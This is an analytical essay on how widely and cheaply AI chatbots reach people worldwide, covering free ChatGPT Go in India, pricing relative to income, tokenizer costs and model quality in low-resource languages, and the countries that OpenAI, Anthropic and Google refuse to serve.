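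On 4 November 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year for anyone in India who signed up during a promotional period. According to Sakshi Post's *ChatGPT Go Free for Indians*, users had to be physically in the country and add a card or UPI account, and billing would start automatically after the year unless they cancelled. Existing Go subscribers also got 12 free months. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to help more people across India benefit from advanced AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) called the offer part of a bid to capture a market of 1.4 billion people.

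ChatGPT Go had reached nearly 90 markets by late October 2025 and 171 countries by January 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) announced that it was available everywhere ChatGPT operates. It cost $8 a month in the United States and had local prices in some other markets. OpenAI called Go its fastest-growing plan, though that growth may include Indian users who were paying nothing. In February, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India across all plans.

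The first free years ended on 4 November 2026, and Go began to renew at ₹399 a month for people who had not cancelled, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon*. Some users who tried to cancel reportedly received an offer of ₹99 a month for three months. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* describes getting the discount by giving price as the reason for leaving and naming Gemini as the alternative. OpenAI hasn't explained the offer, but it looks like an ordinary attempt to keep customers who might switch to a rival.

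OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people took the free year or how many stayed afterwards. If a Go user cost OpenAI $1 a month to serve, for example, the free year would cost $12 per person, and each person who stayed would then bring in $3.40 a month after that monthly cost, before tax and payment fees. OpenAI would need only about 30% of users to stay for one paid year, or about 10% to stay for three, to recover the cost of the free year.

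Users who left Go lost less than they would have a year earlier. Go's main attraction at launch was its larger message allowance, but since August 2026 free users have had unlimited text chats with the same model. The two plans now differ mostly in files, images, voice and memory.

### Rival offers and student plans

OpenAI's competitors also gave away subscriptions in India. In July 2025, the telephone company Airtel began giving customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service. Its rival Jio followed on 30 October with 18 months of Google AI Pro, worth ₹35,100. The offer is a way for Jio to sell phone plans, because customers keep it only while they pay for an unlimited 5G plan of at least ₹349 a month (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*).

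Perplexity's promotion shows how a free year can lead to an unwanted bill. The offer required no card at first, but about six months in, Perplexity asked users to add one to keep their access. Airtel said nobody would be charged by default, but Perplexity emailed users that the plan would renew unless they cancelled. Business Today reported that when the first free years ended in July 2026, some users were charged and complained on X. Jio's earliest customers have free Google AI Pro until about the end of April 2027, so it is too early to know how many will pay for it.

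Students have had similar offers. In spring 2025 OpenAI gave university students in the United States and Canada temporary free access to ChatGPT Plus, and that July Google offered Indian students a free year of AI Pro. OpenAI also lists ChatGPT Go among its initiatives for India, alongside an education campaign and AI literacy courses. Students have little money now but may choose software for an employer in a few years, so a company would have good reason to offer them free access even without a mission to benefit humanity.

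Competition alone seems enough to explain why OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year in India, so it is hard to attribute the offer to the company's pledge to benefit all of humanity. Perplexity isn't known for such a pledge, yet it made its Indian offer first. Jio and Airtel have a commercial motive too, because they want to keep their phone customers.

### How affordable a subscription is

A price that looks low in San Francisco can be a large share of an income elsewhere. The table shows the monthly price of Plus and Go as a share of average monthly income in the United States, India and Malawi, a low-income country in southern Africa. The incomes are rounded and close to World Bank estimates of national income per person.

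The other costs are illustrative, except for Indian data, which is priced at Jio's ₹349 plan. They are based on a $100 phone that lasts three years, mobile data at $25 a month in the United States and $5 in Malawi, and about 10 cents of electricity in the United States and India. Most homes in Malawi have no grid connection, so the example includes $1 a month there for charging a phone at a shop. It uses American subscription prices for Malawi.

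| Monthly cost (share of income) | United States | India | Malawi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $7,000 | $220 | $50 |
| Plus | $20 (0.3%) | $22 (10%) | $20 (40%) |
| Go | $8 (0.1%) | $4.40 (2%) | $8 (16%) |
| Phone, data and electricity | $28 (0.4%) | $7 (3%) | $9 (18%) |
| All of these with Go instead of Plus | $36 (0.5%) | $11 (5%) | $17 (34%) |
| All of these with Plus instead of Go | $48 (0.7%) | $29 (13%) | $29 (58%) |

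OpenAI's Indian discount applies only to Go. Plus costs slightly more in India than in the United States, perhaps because Indian prices usually include tax. A Go subscription costs about 2% of an average Indian income, which is like an average American paying $140 a month. Even at the Indian price, it would cost about 9% of an average income in Malawi.

Using the free tier would also cost someone in Malawi money. A phone, data and electricity would take 18% of the average income in this example, more than a Go subscription would. Many people already have a phone for other reasons, so using ChatGPT on it may add little cost. For someone without a phone, a free year of Go would remove less than half the total cost. Incomes also vary widely within countries, and a typical person earns less than the average where a few people earn a great deal.

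OpenAI can also withdraw a regional discount. In June 2026 it doubled the price of Plus in Turkey from 499.99 to 999.99 lira a month, according to Tamindir's *ChatGPT'nin Cevapları Değişiyor*. Go costs 249.99 lira there. Inflation may account for some of the increase, but neither the Charter nor the 2026 principles committed OpenAI to a price for Turkish subscribers.

### Why developers pay the same price everywhere

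Regional prices are common for subscriptions but rare for application programming interfaces (APIs), through which developers send text to a model from their own software. A developer in Lilongwe usually pays the same dollar price per token as one in London. Even at the same price per token, a model can cost more to use in some languages, because the same meaning takes more tokens to express.

The main reason is resale. A personal subscription is hard to resell because it comes with an account, usage limits and an interface designed for one person, and the company can check the user's location and payment method. An API customer buys in bulk, and its software can pass on requests from anyone in the world. If OpenAI halved its API price in India, a reseller could set up there, buy tokens at 50% of the American price and sell them to American companies at 75%. OpenAI would lose revenue from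 its largest customers, and much of the discount would go to the reseller and to companies that could already afford the full price.

OpenAI could limit the damage from resale by capping discounted accounts or by checking that buyers are local schools, clinics or small businesses. Those checks cost money and would miss some resellers. Small capped credits would be easier to protect from resale than a lower price for a whole country, but they wouldn't support a fast-growing business.

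A uniform price also becomes less of an obstacle as it falls. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs a tenth as much per token as its predecessor from a year earlier. Willison found that it splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the saving for that text is closer to 87%. Even without a pledge, cheaper models probably helped developers in poor countries more in that year than a regional discount would have.

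### Whether wider access cost OpenAI revenue

OpenAI argues that serving everyone is its mission and that ads and subscriptions are ways to pay for it. Altman writes that OpenAI wants truly general AI to reach as many people as possible. He says the company's belief in universal prosperity drove its decision to buy huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small.

OpenAI may instead be offering free and cheaper access to buy market share. More users bring more advertising, training data and potential subscribers. CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* says the October expansion was meant to raise revenue ahead of a possible stock market listing, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* connects it to the cost of AI. Investors have often funded technology companies that lost money while they grew, so heavy spending on computing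 doesn't show whether a company is pursuing a mission or a growth strategy.

Both explanations can be true, and they mostly predict the same decisions. They come apart when OpenAI gives something to people who are unlikely ever to earn it money, or turns down money it could have had. Some of its decisions come close:

- **Free months for existing Go subscribers.** These customers were already paying ₹399 a month, so OpenAI gave up revenue it would otherwise have received. But charging them while new customers paid nothing would have encouraged them to cancel and sign up again.
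- **Unlimited free text.** This removed one of the main reasons to buy Go. It also gave OpenAI more conversations next to which to place ads, three weeks before it opened ad sales in India.
- **Limits on advertising.** At launch, OpenAI kept ads away from users it believed were under 18 and from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It gave up money by doing so, but it tied the rules to a test and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Ads beside a teenager's questions about depression would also have been a scandal.
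- **Free service where there are no ads.** ChatGPT operates in at least 80 countries that its ads had not reached by October 2026. Many users there will never subscribe, and OpenAI serves them anyway.

The timing of the ads is weaker evidence of restraint. PPC Land reports that OpenAI delayed them for months, during which it declared a "code red" in December 2025 and directed its resources elsewhere. OpenAI seems to have postponed the ad revenue because it had more urgent work, not because it had decided to forgo it.

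Free service in countries without ads is the best candidate for a real sacrifice, but it is probably a small one. At an estimated $1.44 a year per text user, serving 100 million such people would cost OpenAI $144 million a year. That spending may turn out to be an investment, since the October expansion brought ads to Nigeria, Bangladesh and Pakistan, and OpenAI plans to add more markets. The sacrifice would be clearer if OpenAI found that a country's users would never cover their costs and kept serving them on the same terms.

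## Languages with little training data

Free access to a chatbot is less useful to people whose language it handles badly. Only about one in five people speaks English, including those who speak it as a second language, yet OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention languages. A company could meet every commitment in the Charter with a model that worked well in only ten languages.

### Why models do worse in some languages

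A language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares how often 30 languages appear in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. English makes up 41% of the pages and German 6%, but Guarani, an official language of Paraguay, makes up only 0.001%. The number of speakers explains little of these differences. Guarani has about six million speakers and Icelandic 370,000, yet the archive has roughly 38 times as many pages in Icelandic.

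The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, adds a second handicap. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of character sequences that were common in a sample of text, and that sample usually contains a lot of English. A common English word gets its own token, while a word in Odia, a language of eastern India, may be split into single letters or even parts of letters.

Developers then refine the model with human feedback. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters prefer. A company can easily hire thousands of English-speaking raters, but it may have none who speak Fijian, so nobody corrects the model's mistakes in that language.

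Developers can also miss the problem because many multilingual tests are translations of English ones. Burkert and colleagues point out that these tests mostly measure factual recall, so a model can pass without a good command of the language's grammar. The translations also keep the subjects of the original tests, and answering a question about American history correctly is little evidence that a model can help someone in Odisha with a land record.

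### What the same text costs in different languages

At $20 per million output tokens, a developer pays 2 cents for a 1,000-token answer in English. If the same answer needs three times as many tokens in another language, it costs 6 cents and takes about three times as long to generate. The model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, also fits only a third as much text in that language.

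According to *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), two studies from 2023 first established the problem for commercial models. Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues compared 22 languages and showed that speakers of some paid much more for the same service. OpenAI has since doubled its tokenizer's vocabulary to about 200,000 tokens, starting with GPT-4o in 2024, and used the same tokenizer for GPT-5.

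The table replaces the factor of three with measured ratios. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured those for Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Santali on 2,009 professionally translated sentences. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured the others on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The last two columns show the example above with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

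| Language | Tokens relative to English, GPT-4 | Tokens relative to English, GPT-4o | Cost of the 2-cent answer | Text that fits, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 3.1 cents | 64% |
| Quechua | 1.76 | 1.59 | 3.2 cents | 63% |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 4.0 cents | 51% |
| Guarani | 2.53 | 2.11 | 4.2 cents | 47% |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 6.3 cents | 32% |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 10.0 cents | 20% |
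| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 13.5 cents | 15% |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 27.4 cents | 7% |

The new tokenizer cut the cost of processing Hindi text by two-thirds but slightly raised the cost for Santali, which has several million speakers and its own script. OpenAI had a business reason to improve Hindi first, because it pays for the computing behind every token and India has far more Hindi speakers than Santali speakers.

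The ratio depends on the text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports 2.37 for Yoruba, using programming lessons instead of a legal declaration. Somide's figure is only 1.85, but he compares tokens per word, which understates the ratio for a language that uses many short words.

Developers can close most of this gap with better tokenizers. By Somide's measure, Amharic needs 7.36 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's tokenizer, but 2.47 times as many with the one in Google's Gemma 4. A tokenizer from Sarvam, an Indian company, lowers the ratio for Odia to 1.43. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes an experimental tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 512,000 tokens, that can write Hindi in 3% more tokens than GPT-4o needs for English.

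The choice of model can affect cost even more than the tokenizer does. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service bot handling 100,000 chats would cost about ₹57,000 a month in English and ₹284,000 in Odia with GPT-4o. With Sarvam's largest model, the Odia version would cost about ₹5,100, although they didn't compare the quality of the answers.

People who use ChatGPT's free plan don't pay by the token, so OpenAI bears the extra cost. If OpenAI's current free model still uses the same tokenizer, the $1.44 a year estimated earlier for an ordinary text user would be nearly $10 for someone who writes in Amharic. The higher cost makes Amharic speakers harder to serve at a profit, and advertisers are also likely to pay less to reach them.

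### How well models perform

Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, tested 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Each model translated the same English passages into 29 languages and back. Three AI judges then scored how much of the meaning was preserved, and the researchers checked the judges against professional human annotators.

On the hardest half of the passages, the average score was 0.88 out of 1 for German, 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. English has no score because it was the source language, so German is the closest to a baseline. Scores rose with a language's share of the web, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite its tiny share of the web, perhaps because the European Union translates its laws and documents into all its official languages, including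 Maltese.

These averages include old and weak models. In the ten languages with the least data, the average rose from 0.33 for the earliest models to 0.51 for the latest, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. That is fast progress, but even these best scores are below the 0.85 that models now average in well-supported languages. The test also can't show whether the Guarani in the middle would sound natural to a Paraguayan, because the judges saw only English.

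In evaluations, AI models perform very differently across African languages that outsiders might group together. Somide collected GPT-4o's results on tests of knowledge, logical inference and mathematics. The model's average accuracy was 74% in Swahili, 69% in Hausa, 59% in Amharic and 37% in Wolof. In Lingala it scored 33% on the inference test, no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

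Somide found no correlation between these scores and the token ratios. GPT-4o handles Amharic fairly well and Wolof badly, even though Amharic is expensive to process and Wolof is cheap. A better tokenizer would therefore save Wolof speakers some money but wouldn't give them a good model, which would probably require training on more Wolof text.

How well a model performs depends as much on the task as on the language. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) covers seven tasks in 14 African languages and finds that every model did better on average in English than in the African languages. Gemini 2.0 could sort texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but models struggled to translate into African languages. People would therefore notice the gap more when using a model to write a letter in Zulu than when using it to sort Zulu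 letters by topic.

Newer models are better at grammar too. *AfriSUD* (2026) tests whether models can identify how words relate to each other in sentences from nine African languages. Given one example, GPT-4o labelled 29% of the relations correctly, GPT-5.2 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52%.

OpenAI built its own test for South Asia, IndQA. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI develops IndQA to improve AI reasoning across India's languages*, it has 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten areas of Indian culture, and 261 local experts helped create it. Writing new questions avoids the problems of translated tests, but it makes languages harder to compare. OpenAI warns in *Introducing IndQA* that the questions differ between languages, so a lower score in Tamil than in Hindi could just mean that the Tamil questions were harder. The company says its models have improved a lot on Indian languages but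 still have substantial room to improve.

### Who is paying to close the gap

The table compares the main efforts by developers and by one community organization, Masakhane. Masakhane is a network of African researchers who build datasets and tools for their own languages.

| Effort | Languages | Known funding | Licence | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Iceland, 2023 | Icelandic | Unknown; volunteers rated answers | Proprietary model | OpenAI trains on the ratings |
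| IndQA, 2025 | 12 Indian languages | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Meta's No Language Left Behind, 2022 | About 200, for translation | Unknown | Open test sentences; non-commercial model | Meta released both |
| Meta's Omnilingual ASR, 2025 | More than 1,600, for speech | Unknown; Meta's partners paid speakers | Open models and recordings | Anyone can copy and reuse it |
| Google Translate expansion, 2024 | 110 added | Unknown | Proprietary service | Google |
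| Masakhane | African languages | Includes $3 million that Google announced in 2025 | Varies by dataset | African researchers and their partners |

OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* says that Iceland's president at the time, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, initiated the country's partnership with OpenAI, and that the company hoped it would also help other languages with few resources. According to Nextatlas' *GPT 4 for Icelandic Language*, 40 volunteers wrote prompts in Icelandic, chose the best of four answers from GPT-4 and corrected it. OpenAI used their feedback to train the model. This directly addressed the shortage of raters, but it relied on people willing to work without pay.

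Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, announced in November 2023 that GPT-4's knowledge of Icelandic had improved, though as a partner it had an interest in the project's success. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, proposed a playbook for other small languages. According to Maginative's *Welsh Government Partners with OpenAI to improve Welsh language ChatGPT*, OpenAI went on to work with the Welsh government and said it was also working on Hausa and Yoruba. The Welsh project is to create open data archives, which Welsh researchers and OpenAI's competitors can also use.

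Public funding for Icelandic seems to have been larger than corporate funding. The University of Iceland reports that it and Miðeind were to get about a fifth of a €7 million grant, or about €1.4 million, for TrustLLM, a European project to build a model for Germanic languages. Microsoft gave another Icelandic project about six million krónur, or roughly €40,000, according to the university's *Microsoft funds Icelandic language technology project*.

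OpenAI's mission is a plausible reason for its work with Iceland, because a country of fewer than 400,000 people is too small to be an important market. But the work probably cost little, and the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) gave OpenAI favourable publicity on the day it launched GPT-4. OpenAI's work in India is easier to explain without the mission, since India is ChatGPT's second-largest market.

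Meta has covered many more languages, and released more for free, without a comparable pledge in its mission statement. Its speech system supports more than 500 languages that no earlier speech system had covered. Local organizations recruited and paid native speakers, and VentureBeat's *Meta returns to open source AI with Omnilingual ASR models* reports that the resulting collection contains 3,350 hours of speech in 348 languages. VentureBeat calls the release a calculated attempt to regain control of how Meta is portrayed after a disappointing language model. Meta also runs social networks in much of the world, so it has a commercial use for speech and translation in small languages.

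Speech recognition systems can do less than the number of languages they support suggests. Slator's *What is Meta's Omnilingual ASR* reports that the system got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the 1,570 languages tested, or about 1,225. A transcript that meets this standard could still have almost one wrong letter for every two five-letter words.

### A test of universal benefit

A company that wants to benefit everyone could measure its progress by the share of people who can use its model in their first language at or above a stated quality. The calculation is simple:

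1. Choose a test whose scores are comparable across languages.
2. Set a pass mark before seeing the results.
3. Add up the first-language speakers of every language that passes.
4. Divide by the world's population.

GPT-4o's scores in the 15 African languages that Somide compared show how much the pass mark matters. The speaker numbers below are rough estimates, and the shares are of the 314 million first-language speakers of these languages.

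| Pass mark | Languages that pass | First-language speakers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | All but Wolof | 308 million | 98% |
| 60% | 10 of 15 | 237 million | 75% |
| 63% | 8 of 15 | 160 million | 51% |
| 65% | Swahili, Hausa and Shona | 72 million | 23% |
| 70% | Swahili | 5 million | 2% |

Raising the pass mark from 60% to 63% removes 77 million people from the total, because Igbo and Oromo both scored 62.8%. A company that saw the results before setting the pass mark could easily choose a flattering one.

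Whether to count second-language speakers matters just as much. About five million people grew up speaking Swahili and perhaps 90 million speak it, so including second-language speakers would increase the number of people covered at the highest pass mark about eighteenfold. There is a reasonable case for including them, since many people already work and study in a second language. But people who never learned one have often had less schooling, and developers who pledge to benefit everyone should reach them too.

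No existing test covers enough languages to calculate the figure for the whole world, but a rough range is possible. If a model passes in the ten best-supported languages on Burkert and colleagues' list, which include English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, it passes in the first language of just under three billion people, or about 35% of humanity. Adding second-language speakers gives 4.4 billion, or 54%, but the true total is lower because this counts many bilingual people twice. The list leaves out Hindi and Bengali, which together have almost 600 million first-language speakers. If the model also passed in those two, the 35% would rise by about seven percentage points.

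By this measure, Icelandic was an odd language to start with. Perfect performance in Icelandic would add less than 0.005% of humanity to the score, and most Icelanders also speak English. A company trying to raise its score would work on Bengali or Hausa first and might never get to Fijian. It could avoid neglecting small languages by also setting a minimum quality for every language. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published either kind of target, so outsiders have no agreed standard for judging its progress.

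### Objections to collecting a language

Some communities don't want technology companies to collect their language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition from recordings its community contributed, and refused to give them to large technology companies. OpenAI's speech system Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the web. People at Te Hiku objected that OpenAI had not asked Māori for permission and could profit from a language that earlier governments had tried to suppress. Te Hiku's licence allows outsiders to use its data only for projects that benefit Māori.

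Supporters of collection reply that staying out also puts a language at risk. In *Icelandic is in danger of dying out because of AI*, Iceland's former prime minister Katrín Jakobsdóttir describes young Icelanders as surrounded by English online. If the best AI tools work only in English, they give people another reason to switch. Iceland decided that getting Icelandic into the models was safer, and its elected government could make that decision openly. Speakers of many minority languages have no comparable institution to represent them.

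Meta's approach answers part of the objection, because the speakers agreed to record and were paid. But paying individuals doesn't show that the wider community consents. An open licence also makes it practically impossible to withdraw the recordings, and it lets a foreign company use them to compete with a local one. Te Hiku's licence prevents this loss of control, but it also lets fewer people build useful tools.

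Câmara argues that contributing data gives a community little power, since the company that trained the original model still decides its vocabulary and licence. He founded a Brazilian company that is developing an alternative, so he has a stake in the argument. Still, Icelandic volunteers could correct GPT-4's answers but had no say over how its tokenizer split their words.

The coverage test could make this conflict worse if it counted every refusal as a failure, because a company could raise its score by ignoring the refusal. Reporting communities that refuse separately would be fairer. Refusing is also easier for Māori speakers, nearly all of whom can use a model in English, than it would be for people who speak only a language that no model handles well.

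## Countries and users that are refused service

OpenAI's Charter promises to benefit all of humanity and makes no exception for any country. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the places where people may use their services, and none of the lists includes China, where about one in six people live.

### Which countries the lists leave out

The table compares OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list of Gemini API regions, as posted between April and June 2026. Populations are rounded and close to United Nations estimates for mid-2025, when the world had about 8.2 billion people.

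| Places | People | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong and Macau | 1,424 million | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Russia and Belarus | 153 million | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba | 156 million | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Venezuela | 29 million | Refused | Refused | Served |
| Afghanistan and Myanmar | 99 million | Served | Refused | Refused |
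| Ethiopia, DR Congo, Sudan, Yemen, Mali, Somalia, South Sudan, Libya, Nicaragua, Central African Republic and Eritrea | 423 million | Served | Refused | Served |
| **Total refused** | | **1.76 billion (21%)** | **2.28 billion (28%)** | **1.83 billion (22%)** |

China accounts for most of every total. Without the mainland, OpenAI refuses about 345 million people, Google 415 million and Anthropic 866 million.

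The totals are approximate for other reasons too. They leave out Kosovo, which only Google lists, and the parts of Ukraine that OpenAI excludes under "certain exceptions", presumably those under Russian occupation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* omits the same countries as its API list. Google's list covers only the Gemini API and AI Studio, a tool for developers. Countries missing from it may still have some access to Gemini, because Google suggests that developers there try Vertex AI, its business cloud service.

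Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American companies working under the same US law, but Anthropic refuses service to about 550 million people in 14 countries that OpenAI, Google or both serve. Ethiopia is the largest, with about 135 million people. As a result, most Amharic speakers couldn't use Claude even if its Amharic were excellent.

### When the local government also blocks the service

China's government blocks ChatGPT and requires companies to pass a security review and register any chatbot they offer to the public. If OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, it would still need the government's permission to reach most people there. Far fewer than the 1.76 billion people OpenAI refuses would therefore gain access if it stopped refusing them.

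Hong Kong's government doesn't block ChatGPT, so it is the companies that have chosen not to serve the city's 7.4 million residents. Turkmenistan is on all three lists of supported countries, but its government blocks much of the internet.

The companies' own barriers are also imperfect. OpenAI blocks people who pay with a card or account from an unsupported country, and its help pages warn that customers who travel to one may see errors after they return. But people can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or buy access from a reseller, which is much easier for those with money and technical skill.

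### Why companies refuse, and whether they have a choice

OpenAI doesn't publish a separate list of unsupported countries, and none of the three companies explains every omission. Comparing their lists with the law and their public statements suggests five reasons for omitting a country.

| Ground | Example | Did the developer have a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and export law | Cuba, Iran and North Korea | Very little, though it can ask the US government for a licence |
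| Privacy or safety regulation | Late launches in the European Union | Usually yes, because it could comply sooner or accept more legal risk |
| Security | Claude Mythos, for vetted organizations only | Yes, unless a government orders the restriction |
| Fear of helping a rival state | Chinese-owned companies abroad | Yes |
| Lack of commercial interest | Possibly Ethiopia and Mali | Yes |

The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Access* attributes Google's absence from Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba to US export controls and sanctions. That is broadly right, but the law allows some exceptions. Since 2022 a general licence from the US Treasury has let companies offer Iranians many online services, including chat, online learning and automated translation. The licence doesn't name AI models, but a company that wanted to serve Iran could ask the Treasury whether it covers them. The United States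 ended most of its sanctions on Syria in 2025, yet Syria was still missing from all three lists the following spring. Remaining export controls may explain the delay, or the companies may have had little reason to hurry.

US law does not explain the differences between the lists well. Google serves Venezuela, so the law evidently allows an American company to do so. Many of the countries that only Anthropic excludes are under narrower US sanctions, which forbid business with particular people and groups. A company that operates there has to screen its customers, and Anthropic may have decided that it would earn too little to justify the work. If so, these exclusions are the hardest to reconcile with a purpose of benefiting humanity, because nobody claims that they make anyone safer.

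Regulators have occasionally forced a company to suspend service in a country. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on that data, gave people too little information and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Although OpenAI had to obey the order, it could have made these changes before launch.

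Companies have more often withheld their products from a country before any regulator told them to. Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. Anthropic opened Claude to 95 countries that October but didn't launch it in the EU until May 2024. VentureBeat noted that the 95 also excluded Canada, where ChatGPT was available but Bard was not. All three companies faced the same Canadian law, so Anthropic and Google either chose to be more cautious than OpenAI or had other priorities.

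### OpenAI's 2024 block on API traffic

China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many Chinese developers used its API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed some of them that it had detected traffic from an unsupported region and would take further measures to block such traffic from 9 July. It gave no reason except that it didn't support access from those places.

The block mainly threatened small companies that had built products on OpenAI's models, though OpenAI didn't publish how many. Within days the Chinese AI developers Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were offering these companies free tokens and help with switching. OpenAI thus gave its Chinese competitors customers who already knew how to build on a language model.

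Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and said that nothing had changed for its customers. Eligible businesses in China could still use models that ran in data centres elsewhere. A large company with a Microsoft contract therefore kept the access that a start-up with an OpenAI account lost. Security concerns could partly justify this difference, because Microsoft knows more about its corporate customers than OpenAI knows about someone with an API key. But a general fear of helping China would have been a reason to close both routes, if OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allowed it.

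### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already refused customers in China, but a Chinese company could still buy Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this on 4 September 2025 by barring any organization controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such a region.

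Suppose a Beijing company owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns all of a software firm in Dublin. The Dublin firm can't use Claude, even if all its employees are Irish. A Chinese citizen who lives in Dublin can still use it, because the rule applies to organizations. A firm with exactly 50% Chinese ownership passes the numerical test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Chinese owner controlled it in practice.

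Anthropic justifies its restrictions by arguing that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services, and that a subsidiary of such a company could use Claude to build tools for a hostile military. It adds that these companies could use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to improve their own AI and compete with companies from the United States and its allies.

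The rule is broader than those reasons because it covers companies from every region that Anthropic doesn't support. As written, it also bars the Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian bank. Anthropic mentions China three times in its announcement but gives no reason why an Ethiopian bank's owners would be dangerous.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. In November 2025 Trae, a coding tool from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, stopped offering Claude to its users outside China. Zhipu again advertised help with switching. Yao Shunyu, an AI researcher who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave.

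Giving up that much revenue is good evidence that a commitment influenced Anthropic. But the commitment Anthropic cites is to make AI "advance democratic interests", and the announcement doesn't mention humanity. The company also had something to gain, because the rule makes it harder for competitors to copy Claude. It might also have hoped for goodwill in Washington, but by March 2026 the Pentagon was moving to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

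### Vetted access to the most capable models

In 2026, developers began to restrict their strongest models even in countries they serve. A model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so companies have given the full model to organizations they have checked and given everyone else a version that refuses risky requests.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organizations such as power, water and healthcare providers and software suppliers, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It said it couldn't yet release the model generally because no developer had strong enough safeguards against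 misuse. It expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need such capabilities, far more than the first 200 or so.

Anthropic didn't name the countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, and describes them as friendly to the United States. The list may be incomplete, but India is the only country on it that isn't high-income, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

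OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to corporate customers in its Trusted Access programme, according to UNN's *OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published which countries those customers came from. A week later, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, it offered American federal, state, local and tribal governments free licences, half-price usage and expanded access for their cyber defenders. OpenAI has separate agreements with other governments, but no comparable public list of foreign institutions with early access to Astra's cyber functions has been found.

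The controls have since become more detailed. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorized security research and released in November to a few approved customers. These customers are in the Daybreak Red tier, which is for work such as simulated attacks, and by default they must connect from approved networks. Another tier, Daybreak Blue, gives defenders early access to Astra, and OpenAI is opening that tier to more organizations and to individual researchers. Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic now has three access tiers.

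### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

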